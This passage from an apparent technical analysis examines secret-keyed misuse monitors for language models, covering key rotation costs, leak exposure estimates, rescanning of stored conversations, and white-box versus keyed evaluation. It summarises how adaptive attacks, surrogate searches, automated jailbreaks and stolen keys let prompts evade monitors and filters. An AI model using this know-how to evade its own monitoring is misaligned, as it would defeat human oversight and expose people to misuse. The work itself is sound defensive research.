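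Nobody has published a figure for a model a hundred times larger. As a rough estimate, a 700-billion-parameter model would need 400 GPU-hours if the provider used the same training examples and the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Memory is a bigger constraint, because training has to hold the frozen copy, the copy being trained, and one correction for each parameter. At two bytes per number, these take up 4,200 gigabytes. An A6000 holds 48 gigabytes, so the provider would need at least 88 cards, which would finish in under five hours if they divided the work perfectly. If the cards lost half their time to coordination, the job would take about nine hours and use 800 GPU-hours, which would cost $800 at an assumed price of $1 per GPU-hour.

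The estimate could be far too high or far too low. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Beam, for example, uses 23 billion of its 501 billion. A 700-billion-parameter model with the same proportions would need about 5% of the arithmetic, though just as much memory. But Aremu and colleagues cut their training texts off at 512 tokens, while the median training session for Beam's probe was 18,600 tokens long, according to Alfano and colleagues. Training on the same number of examples at that length would raise the 400 GPU-hours to about 14,500.

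A large AI company could afford even that every month. The testing and release steps are harder to speed up. If they take two weeks, a company that changes its key monthly will spend half its time preparing the next model.

### Each key produces a different model

Aremu and colleagues trained watermarked models with ten random seeds and reported how much the benchmark scores varied. The last two columns below are calculated from their standard deviations, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. All figures are in percentage points.

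| Benchmark | Standard deviation between seeds | Average change from one key to the next | Expected gap between the best and worst of 12 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| IFEval | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| MATH-Hard | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| HumanEval | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.9 |

Some of this variation may come from other randomness in training and not from the direction itself. Either way, the provider has a slightly different product after each rotation. A company that has built software on the model might find one month that the model has become a little worse at arithmetic, and the provider would not want to explain why.

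A provider could train several candidates and deploy the best one. Choosing among eight keys reveals at most three bits about a 256-bit seed, so it does no real harm to secrecy. It might be useful to choose the candidate that catches the most prompts known to have evaded the old monitor. Transfer varied widely between pairs of keys in Aremu and colleagues' tests, so a provider with several candidates might find one with low transfer from the old key, though nobody has tested choosing a key this way.

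### Cheaper replacements

Replacing a key takes minutes and needs no training if the new key doesn't have to change the monitor's decisions. In many language models, an engineer can rotate all the activations in the same way and adjust the weights to compensate, so that the model writes the same text as before. The secret direction rotates too, so the old one no longer works. But every response gets the same score as before, so every prompt that evaded the old monitor evades the new one.

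A more promising way to save money is to put the key in a probe beside the model. The provider then doesn't have to fine-tune the model or repeat its capability tests. Beam's probe has less than a millionth as many parameters as Beam. To train it, Alfano and colleagues ran 2.1 billion tokens of recorded text through the unmodified model. The probe reads 5,120 numbers per token from one layer, so a provider could store these numbers for all the tokens in about 22 terabytes and train each new probe without running Beam again.

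Installing a probe can be simple too. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents open-source software that attaches probes to a running language model through a configuration file. A probe can run in the path of the response, where it can stop the model, or alongside it, where it adds no delay. A provider could run a new probe alongside real traffic for a few days, set its threshold, and then turn on blocking.

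Real traffic matters because a threshold that suits one kind of use may not suit another. Alfano and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless sessions in their validation data. At that threshold, their probe flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a public collection of coding work, but 19.3% of those in a small set from the red-teaming company Gray Swan.

It is hard to make a keyed probe's key affect which attacks work. Attacks transferred between separately trained copies of ActProbe, and between copies of Google's file classifier in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, so changing only the training seed does little to replace the key.

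The key could instead select the probe's architecture and the layer it reads. Alfano and colleagues compared six architectures, and at the looser threshold each caught between 92.7% and 94.8% of harmful sessions. A provider could therefore vary the design without losing much accuracy. But the researchers don't report whether the six missed the same sessions. They also considered only three layers, so an attacker could train a probe for each of the 18 combinations.

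A key can be hard to replace even when it's kept outside the model's weights. AprilPyone and Kiya's image defence keeps its key separate from the classifier's parameters, but the classifier works only on images scrambled with the key used in training, so changing the key means retraining the classifier.

The third option is to draw fresh randomness for every request, as in the earlier example of picking 20 probes from a pool of 1,000. This avoids replacing a key but requires extra computing on each request. With 64 simultaneous users, adding a single probe to the cards that ran Beam cut output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. A dedicated card reduced the loss to 0.6%. Twenty probes would presumably add more overhead. AprilPyone and Kiya similarly object that applying many random changes to every picture, as one image defence does, takes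 a lot of computing and makes the classifier less accurate when nobody is attacking it.

| Design | What the provider must do to replace the secret | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Direction trained into the model | Train, test and release a new model, over days or weeks | About one percentage point of capability, and a product that stays the same |
| Keyed probe beside the model | Train a new probe and set its threshold, over hours or days | Independence between keys, unless someone finds a better way to vary the probes |
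| Fresh randomness for each request | Nothing | Computing power on every request, and protection against people who retry |

The times are estimates. If the 1,000 probes in the third design share a weakness, the provider has to replace the whole pool, because drawing a new selection from it won't help.

### How much a schedule reduces exposure

Scheduled rotation limits how long a thief can use a key that nobody knows is stolen. Suppose a key has a 1% chance of leaking each month, and the provider replaces it immediately on discovering a leak. Let T be the number of months between scheduled changes and D the number of months before the provider discovers a leak. The thief can use the key until the discovery or the next scheduled change, whichever comes first. For a leak at a random moment, that lasts on average

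D − D²/(2T)

months if D is less than T, and T/2 months otherwise. With yearly changes and a three-month delay, the average is 3 − 9/24, or about 2.6 months. With monthly changes, it is half a month.

If the key has a 1% chance of leaking each month, the provider can expect 0.12 leaks a year. Multiplying that by the number of days a leaked key keeps working gives the expected number of days per year on which a thief has a working key.

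| Delay before discovery | Monthly changes | Yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.7 days | 0.8 days |
| Three months | 1.8 days | 9.6 days |
| A year or more | 1.8 days | 21.9 days |

These are averages over many years, most of which have no leak. If a leak happens and takes three months to discover, the thief can use the key for about 15 days under the monthly schedule and 80 days under the yearly one.

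Evading a monitor leaves so little evidence that a provider would more realistically take months than a week to discover a leaked key. That delay makes regular key changes more valuable. If the provider did discover leaks within a week, the schedule for changing keys would hardly matter.

The calculation slightly favors monthly changes, because it leaves out the risk that a key leaks before it goes into use. If the provider spends two weeks testing each new model, someone could steal the key during that time and then have it for the whole month. If the risk during testing is also 1% a month, expected exposure doubles to 3.7 days a year under monthly changes, but rises only from 9.6 to 10.0 days under yearly changes with a three-month delay.

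Changing keys more often can increase exposure if keys are most likely to leak during installation. Suppose a key never leaks in normal use but has a 1% chance of leaking each time staff install one, and a leak takes three months to discover. Monthly changes give 12 chances a year of a one-month exposure, since the next change ends it, for an average of 3.7 days of exposure a year. Yearly changes give one chance of a three-month exposure, for an average of 0.9 days. A provider should therefore automate key changes before making them more frequent.

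### When the leak is still open

All these figures are for a thief who gets one key and then loses access. An employee who can read the key store, or an intruder on a serving machine, can take the next key too. If copying it takes two days after each monthly change, the thief has a working key for about 28 days out of 30. If the key changed weekly, the thief would still have a working one for five days out of seven.

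Before switching to a new key, the provider has to close the leak, or at least store the new key on systems the suspected source can't reach. This is hard when nobody knows the source. Microsoft invalidated its stolen signing key without learning how the thieves got it, and a provider in that position can't be sure a replacement is any safer.

Using different keys on different groups of machines could help the provider find the source of a leak. If an attacker's prompts evade one group's monitor almost every time and the others much less often, that group's key is probably the one that leaked. With a watermark, each group would need its own version of the language model. With probes, the provider could do this easily. But if probes with different keys miss mostly the same responses, the prompts will evade every group's monitor, and the provider won't be able to tell which key leaked.

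### Rescanning old conversations

A new key protects future conversations. The provider has to run stored conversations through the new monitor to find out what got past the old one.

The monitor's operator needs to keep the full text of each conversation, including any instructions, tool results and hidden reasoning that the model read, and a record of which account the conversation belonged to. It can't save space by keeping only high-scoring conversations, since it wants the ones that scored low.

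It makes more sense to store the text of sessions and recompute the activations when they are needed, because text takes up much less room. The test sessions for Beam's probe averaged about 41,000 tokens. At four characters per token, storing the text of 100,000 such sessions a day would take about 16 gigabytes daily, or 1.5 terabytes over 90 days. Saving activations from just one layer would take about 42 terabytes a day.

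Some evidence suggests that recomputing works. During a conversation, a language model keeps intermediate results from earlier text in a cache. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) reports that monitors trained on caches from the original conversations performed almost identically to monitors trained on caches rebuilt from the text. The experimenters kept the software versions and numerical precision the same and processed one conversation at a time, so a provider that plans to rescan should record its own settings.

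A watermark adds a complication, because the new model has to read stored responses that the old model wrote. This should be possible, since Aremu and colleagues trained and tested their monitor on BeaverTails responses that Qwen hadn't written, and Alfano and colleagues trained their probe by running other models' conversations through Beam. But nobody appears to have tested whether a monitor with a new key can find responses that an attacker chose because they evaded the old one.

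The closest experiment to rescanning after a key theft is Alfano and colleagues' replay of recorded jailbreaks. Before they added the probe, attackers had at least one unflagged success on 77 of 88 harmful behaviours. Adding it reduced that to 16. These attackers had never tried to evade a monitor like the probe, so rescanning after a real theft would probably miss more.

Rescanning would take a lot of computing, but it is feasible. Thirty days of these sessions contain about 120 billion tokens. A model that uses 23 billion parameters per token would take roughly 3,900 GPU-hours to reread them on modern cards, assuming each card performs 400 trillion operations a second. The provider isn't in a hurry, so it could also give suspicious accounts to a slower, more careful monitor. Alfano and colleagues labelled their training data by having a language model answer a series of policy questions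 about each part of a conversation. That method would be too slow for live traffic but could work well here.

The provider has to keep conversations for at least as long as it takes to discover a leak and build a new monitor. If discovery takes three months and building the monitor takes two weeks, that is three and a half months. Some customers will want their conversations deleted sooner, and a store of everybody's conversations is worth stealing. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days may never learn what a thief did with a stolen key.

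### NIST's case for continuous updates

In June 2026, NIST called for an end to "one and done" security for AI. It recommended that companies constantly search for new attacks, update their safeguards, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. It based this advice on a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

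*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the full proof, which adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns statements of the form "no program shorter than n can produce this text". Suppose a checker could verify such a statement for some forbidden prompt when n is very large. A program shorter than n could then search through all prompts and possible proofs until it found a proof that the checker accepted, and print the corresponding prompt. That program would have produced a text that no program shorter than n can produce, which is a contradiction. So for any checker, there are true statements about forbidden prompts that it can't verify.

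This proof does not establish the conclusion NIST draws from it. The unverifiable statements are about the lengths of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter that blocks every prompt is a finite guardrail, and no prompt evades it. A proof that useful guardrails must fail would have to use the fact that they let harmless prompts through, and this one doesn't. The advice to keep updating is still sound, but a better reason for it is that researchers have often broken defences that looked strong.

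Vassilev doesn't discuss secret keys. Even if every monitor misses some prompt, monitors with different keys could miss different prompts, and an attacker without the key wouldn't know which to send. Vassilev also points out that the proof doesn't tell attackers how to find such prompts. The proof therefore doesn't show whether a keyed monitor can have a low evasion rate.

Changing a key is also different from updating a monitor. An update trains the monitor to recognise attacks it used to miss, but if the update keeps the old key, a thief still has most of what they stole. A new key doesn't correct mistakes in the training labels. Since a watermark needs fine-tuning for either change, the provider should add newly discovered attacks to the training data whenever it changes the key.

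NIST's stated goal is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. Rotating the key raises that cost only for attackers who have learned something about the current key or collected prompts that evade it. An attacker who trains a surrogate with their own key, which takes about 4 GPU-hours for a small model, can keep using it no matter how often the provider changes the real key.

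## Monitors that keep no secret, and what is left when a key leaks

Many machine-learning researchers would rather not depend on a key. They judge a defence by how well it works against an attacker who knows everything about it. A provider that followed this standard would give testers an exact copy of its monitor, let them attack it for as long as they liked, and trust it only to the extent that it withstood their attacks.

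### Why test with nothing hidden

Carlini and colleagues accept small secrets, but their advice on testing covers only white-box attackers. To claim robustness is to claim that no attack works. A tester who lacks information may fail to find one that does for reasons unrelated to the defence, and someone else who later gets that information may succeed.

Rare failures are another reason. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. But attackers don't choose inputs at random, and those who can see inside the system may be able to work out which input will fail.

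Carlini and colleagues are most critical of tests in which the attacker doesn't know that the defence exists. They call passing one "an absolute bare-minimum" that gives no evidence about later attacks. Two researchers in the field once ran such tests to show that some defences failed even against an unaware attacker. In their guide, Carlini and colleagues ask people to stop citing that work as support for the practice.

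### Image classifiers in 2018 and 2020

This strictness comes from experience with image classifiers. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences and found that seven interfered with gradients, the calculations that show an attacker how each small change to an image affects the classifier's output. The interference made the usual attacks fail without making the classifier much harder to fool. Once the researchers worked around it, accuracy on attacked images fell to 0% for four of the seven defences, and to 5% and 9% for two others.

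One of the other two defences, which trained the classifier on attacked images instead of ordinary ones, held up much better. The classifier still labelled 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. That is far from safe, but it shows that a defence with no secret can remain partly effective against a fully informed attacker.

Researchers then began testing their defences against attacks adapted to them before publishing. Almost none did this in 2017 and nearly all did by 2020, but it didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

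### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a similar study of twelve defences for language models. Three add instructions or markers to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are separate filters, and two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on information hidden from the attacker. The researchers attacked each defence with whichever methods seemed most likely to work, including automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers.

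The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in documents, is typical. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

The filters are the closest of the twelve to misuse monitors. The table shows results for an AI agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack used the same wording every time, while the adaptive one used the filter's scores and verdicts to improve its wording.

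| Filter | Tasks the agent completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard looked perfect against the fixed attack but failed against the adaptive one 71% of the time. It also stopped the agent from doing nearly half of its useful work. PromptGuard didn't interfere with the agent's work but hardly protected the agent. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because filters block unsophisticated attackers.

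The researchers also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes. Competitors didn't know which defences they faced, or whether there were any. The automated search had also attempted 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each of these, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries each. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds took part and the search ran once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Still, the competition shows that hiding a defence's design doesn't stop a crowd of motivated people.

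The study is weaker evidence about misuse monitors than its headline suggests. All six detectors were tested against prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party, and three of the four filters are small models by current standards. But few of the attacks were white-box, and most attackers could see only the defence's outputs or scores, so these defences failed a test that was easier to pass than the one Carlini and colleagues recommend.

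### Deployed classifiers in 2026

The strongest classifiers in commercial use have done much better. Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The red-teamers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of work against Anthropic's newest system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation.

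That is an excellent record, though one vulnerability is too few to show how much the system improved. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts working outside the paid programme found jailbreaks for an intermediate version that worked across all the questions, using a lot of effort and some automated tools.

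AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has since developed a fully automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. It beat both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The Constitutional Classifiers had earlier failed completely only once in more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming. The attacker needs to see only whether the system blocks each request. A secret key might not have prevented this, because the method tests its attacks on the deployed system and doesn't need a copy.

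Other companies' safeguards are far weaker. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) tested several companies' flagship models for the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026. They built jailbreaks by combining components from a set of 67 that were publicly known or adapted, with 1,000 combinations picked at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks.

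| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

These results cover each model's training and its monitors together, so they don't show which of the two blocked the jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that learn from the target's responses, partly because of their cost. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random samples is still consistent with up to 0.3% of all such jailbreaks being universal. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so as many as 300,000 combinations could be universal jailbreaks.

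After the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, the company responded that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks that work on some requests, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### The argument against keys

Someone who accepts the white-box standard can build an argument against keyed monitors from four claims, which are stronger in some places than others.

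A secret key can hide a weak detector, and activation watermarking may be an example. In another version of their paper, *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking* (2026), Aremu and colleagues also tested the monitors on BeaverTails, where the harmful responses were not disguised. At a 1% false-positive rate, Qwen3Guard missed 20% of them, the ActProbe probe missed 27%, and Llama Guard 3 and the watermark each missed 33%. The keyed monitor did no better than the worst public one at recognising undisguised harm, a weakness that the results for attacks prepared on surrogates do not show.

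*Tests that withhold the secret from the attacker have often overstated a monitor's strength.* MELON failed more often once the attacker knew how it worked, and the keyed image classifiers looked strong until somebody designed better attacks. But the cause was that the attackers were too weak, which can happen in a white-box test too. Nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed their designers' own white-box tests.

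Secrets sometimes leak, and a monitor's key has to be stored on many machines. But if a provider's key is compromised for two weeks in a year, the provider still benefits from it for the other fifty.

Researchers should measure a monitor's strength both when attackers don't know its key and when they do. Every cipher would fail the second test, since anyone with the key can read the messages. A cipher can still safely depend entirely on its key, because there is very good evidence that attackers can't guess or extract it. There is no such evidence for a monitor's key, and in tests so far the key has added very little protection per attempt, so a monitor shouldn't depend entirely on it.

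A defender of keyed monitors can reasonably reply that no public misuse monitor is known to have passed the white-box test either. An attacker with an exact copy of a guard model can search until something gets through. A provider that rejected keyed monitors for failing this test would have to reject the alternatives too. Since it still has to run some monitor, it should compare them by how much misuse each lets through.

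The reply doesn't establish that the keyed monitor is better than a public one. For that, we need to know how the two compare once the key has leaked.

### The leaked-key test

A public monitor is in the same position as a keyed monitor whose key has leaked, because attackers can make an exact copy of either. This suggests a direct comparison:

1. Choose a keyed monitor and a good public one that cost about the same to run, and set both to the same false-positive rate.
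2. Give the attackers exact copies of both, including the key.
3. Let them search against each copy with the same methods, harmful requests and computing budget.
4. Count how many candidate prompts they have to try, on average, for each harmful response that gets past each monitor.

The number of candidates attackers must try per success matters because evasion rates don't show which monitor is better here. Attackers with an exact copy of the monitor discard every failure on their own computers, so almost everything they finally send will get through. But a monitor that makes them try 5,000 candidates per success is clearly better than one that makes them try only 50.

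If the keyed monitor performs as well as the public one even when attackers know the key, the key adds protection while it stays secret, and a leak removes only that added protection. If the keyed monitor performs worse, its key was making up for a poor detector, and a leak leaves the provider worse off than if it had used the public monitor.

Suppose a monitor checks for five of a hundred known warning signs, and the provider keeps secret which five. An attacker who doesn't know the five has to avoid all hundred, which is hard, but one who learns them only has to avoid those five, which is easy. If the provider could check all hundred openly, that would work at least as well while the five are secret and far better if they leak.

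A useless key can pass this test. The guard model with a slightly adjustable threshold, described earlier, loses almost no protection when its key leaks, because the key added very little in the first place. The provider therefore needs to measure both how much the key adds while it is secret and how much protection remains after it leaks.

The table shows the available results for three kinds of attacker, with dashes where there are no data. The first four rows give evasion rates from Aremu and colleagues' experiments with AutoDAN. The other rows give the share of attacks that succeeded in quite different tasks, so figures can be compared along a row, but not between the first four monitors and the rest.

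| Monitor | Attacker ignores or doesn't know the design | Attacker knows the design | Attacker also has the key or exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% | – |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% | – |
| ActProbe | 75% | 93% | – |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% | – |
| PIGuard, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | – |
| MELON | 76% | 95% | – |
| Magika | – | 35% | 90% |

The last column would settle the argument, but it is nearly empty. The 100% that Aremu and colleagues report for matching keys doesn't belong there because they had already excluded every prompt that failed.

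In the watermark's row, attackers who know the design seem to be less successful than those who don't. Athalye and colleagues treat a similar pattern, in which black-box attacks beat white-box ones, as a sign that a defence is obstructing the attack without being robust. The watermark's 37% may likewise reflect an obstructed attack rather than a robust defence.

Magika, Google's file classifier, is the only entry with figures for both a secret and a known key, if we treat its training seed as the key. It passes the leaked-key test because the seed doesn't change what the classifier learns to look for, so a Magika with a leaked seed is as good as one that Google had published from the start. But keeping the seed secret added little, since attackers could do nearly as well without it by training several copies of their own.

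Activation watermarking doesn't pass the test automatically, because its key changes what the language model learns, and the BeaverTails result hints that the resulting detector may be weaker than a good guard model. Running the test would take little extra work. When Aremu and colleagues searched for prompts that evaded a surrogate, they were in effect attacking a monitor with a known key. They would only have to report how many candidates each success took, then repeat the search against an exact copy of Qwen3Guard.

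### How often a key can leak before it stops paying

The results of both measurements can be combined. Let q be the share of attacks that come from people who have the key, and let the three evasion rates be those for the keyed monitor while its key is secret, for the same monitor after a leak, and for the public alternative, all against attackers with a fixed budget. The keyed monitor lets less through on average as long as

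q < (ε_public − ε_secret) / (ε_leaked − ε_secret)

Ordinary AutoDAN evaded the watermark 68% of the time, and in the worst case an attacker with the leaked key would always evade it. The highest measured evasion rate against Qwen3Guard, a public monitor, is 88%. At these rates, the watermark would let fewer attacks through than Qwen3Guard as long as less than 20/32, or about 63%, of attackers had the key. An attacker with an exact copy of Qwen3Guard would evade it more than 88% of the time, which raises that limit further.

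The limit falls quickly as the public monitor improves. If attackers evade that monitor 70% of the time, the limit drops to 6%. A key with a 1% chance of leaking each month would be in a thief's hands for about that share of the year, on average, if the provider changed it yearly and never noticed a theft. If attackers evade the public monitor less than 68% of the time, it outperforms the watermark even if the watermark's key never leaks. Improving the public monitor therefore helps a provider more than almost anything it can do to protect the key.

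The average also doesn't account for who the attackers are. People who can steal a key are probably more dangerous than those who copy jailbreaks from a website, so a provider worried about biological weapons should give leaks more weight than the formula does.

### Running keyed and public monitors together

A provider can run both a public monitor and a keyed one, and block a response if either flags it. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful responses, their misses are independent, and an attacker learns nothing from the keyed monitor's surrogates. These assumptions are generous, but they show what each monitor contributes.

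| What the attacker has | Public monitor alone | Keyed monitor alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither monitor | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| A copy of the public monitor | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| A copy of the public monitor, and the key | 100% | 100% | 100%, after trying ten times as many candidates |

The bottom row is disappointing because finding a response that evades both monitors takes 100 candidates on average instead of 10, which is no obstacle to someone searching on their own computer. Layering helps mainly against people who can't run that search. If the key leaks, people who have it but no working copy of the other monitor still face a 90% chance of being flagged. The provider can also shut off a compromised monitor without leaving the model unmonitored.

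In reality the misses won't be independent, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks succeeded even against several detectors combined, and conclude that stacking filters doesn't solve the underlying problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that complicated image defences often depended on only one or two of their parts, and that some combinations were weaker than one of their parts alone.

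Cunningham and colleagues had more success by combining monitors of different types. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with red-teamers, the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, although all three had been trained on similar data. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's caught more attacks than either monitor alone at the same false-positive rate, and more than a pair of text classifiers. However, these were old attacks, and none had been designed to beat the combination.

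A watermark reads activations, so it might complement a guard model as a probe does. It might also miss the same misuse as the guard, because a guard model helped prepare its training data. Nobody appears to have tested the two together. A provider that wanted to try this should train the two monitors on labels from different sources and average their scores. If it instead blocked every response that either monitor flagged, two independent monitors that each flag 1% of harmless responses would together block almost 2%.

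Running both monitors would also help the provider notice a stolen key. Suppose the keyed monitor normally flags 60% of the harmful responses that the public one flags. If the public monitor flags ten responses from one account and the keyed monitor flags none of them, the odds of that happening by chance are about 1 in 10,000. The result would be much less surprising if all ten responses came from versions of a single trick, so staff would have to look at the conversations before concluding that someone had the key. A thief who could also evade the public monitor would never show up in this comparison.
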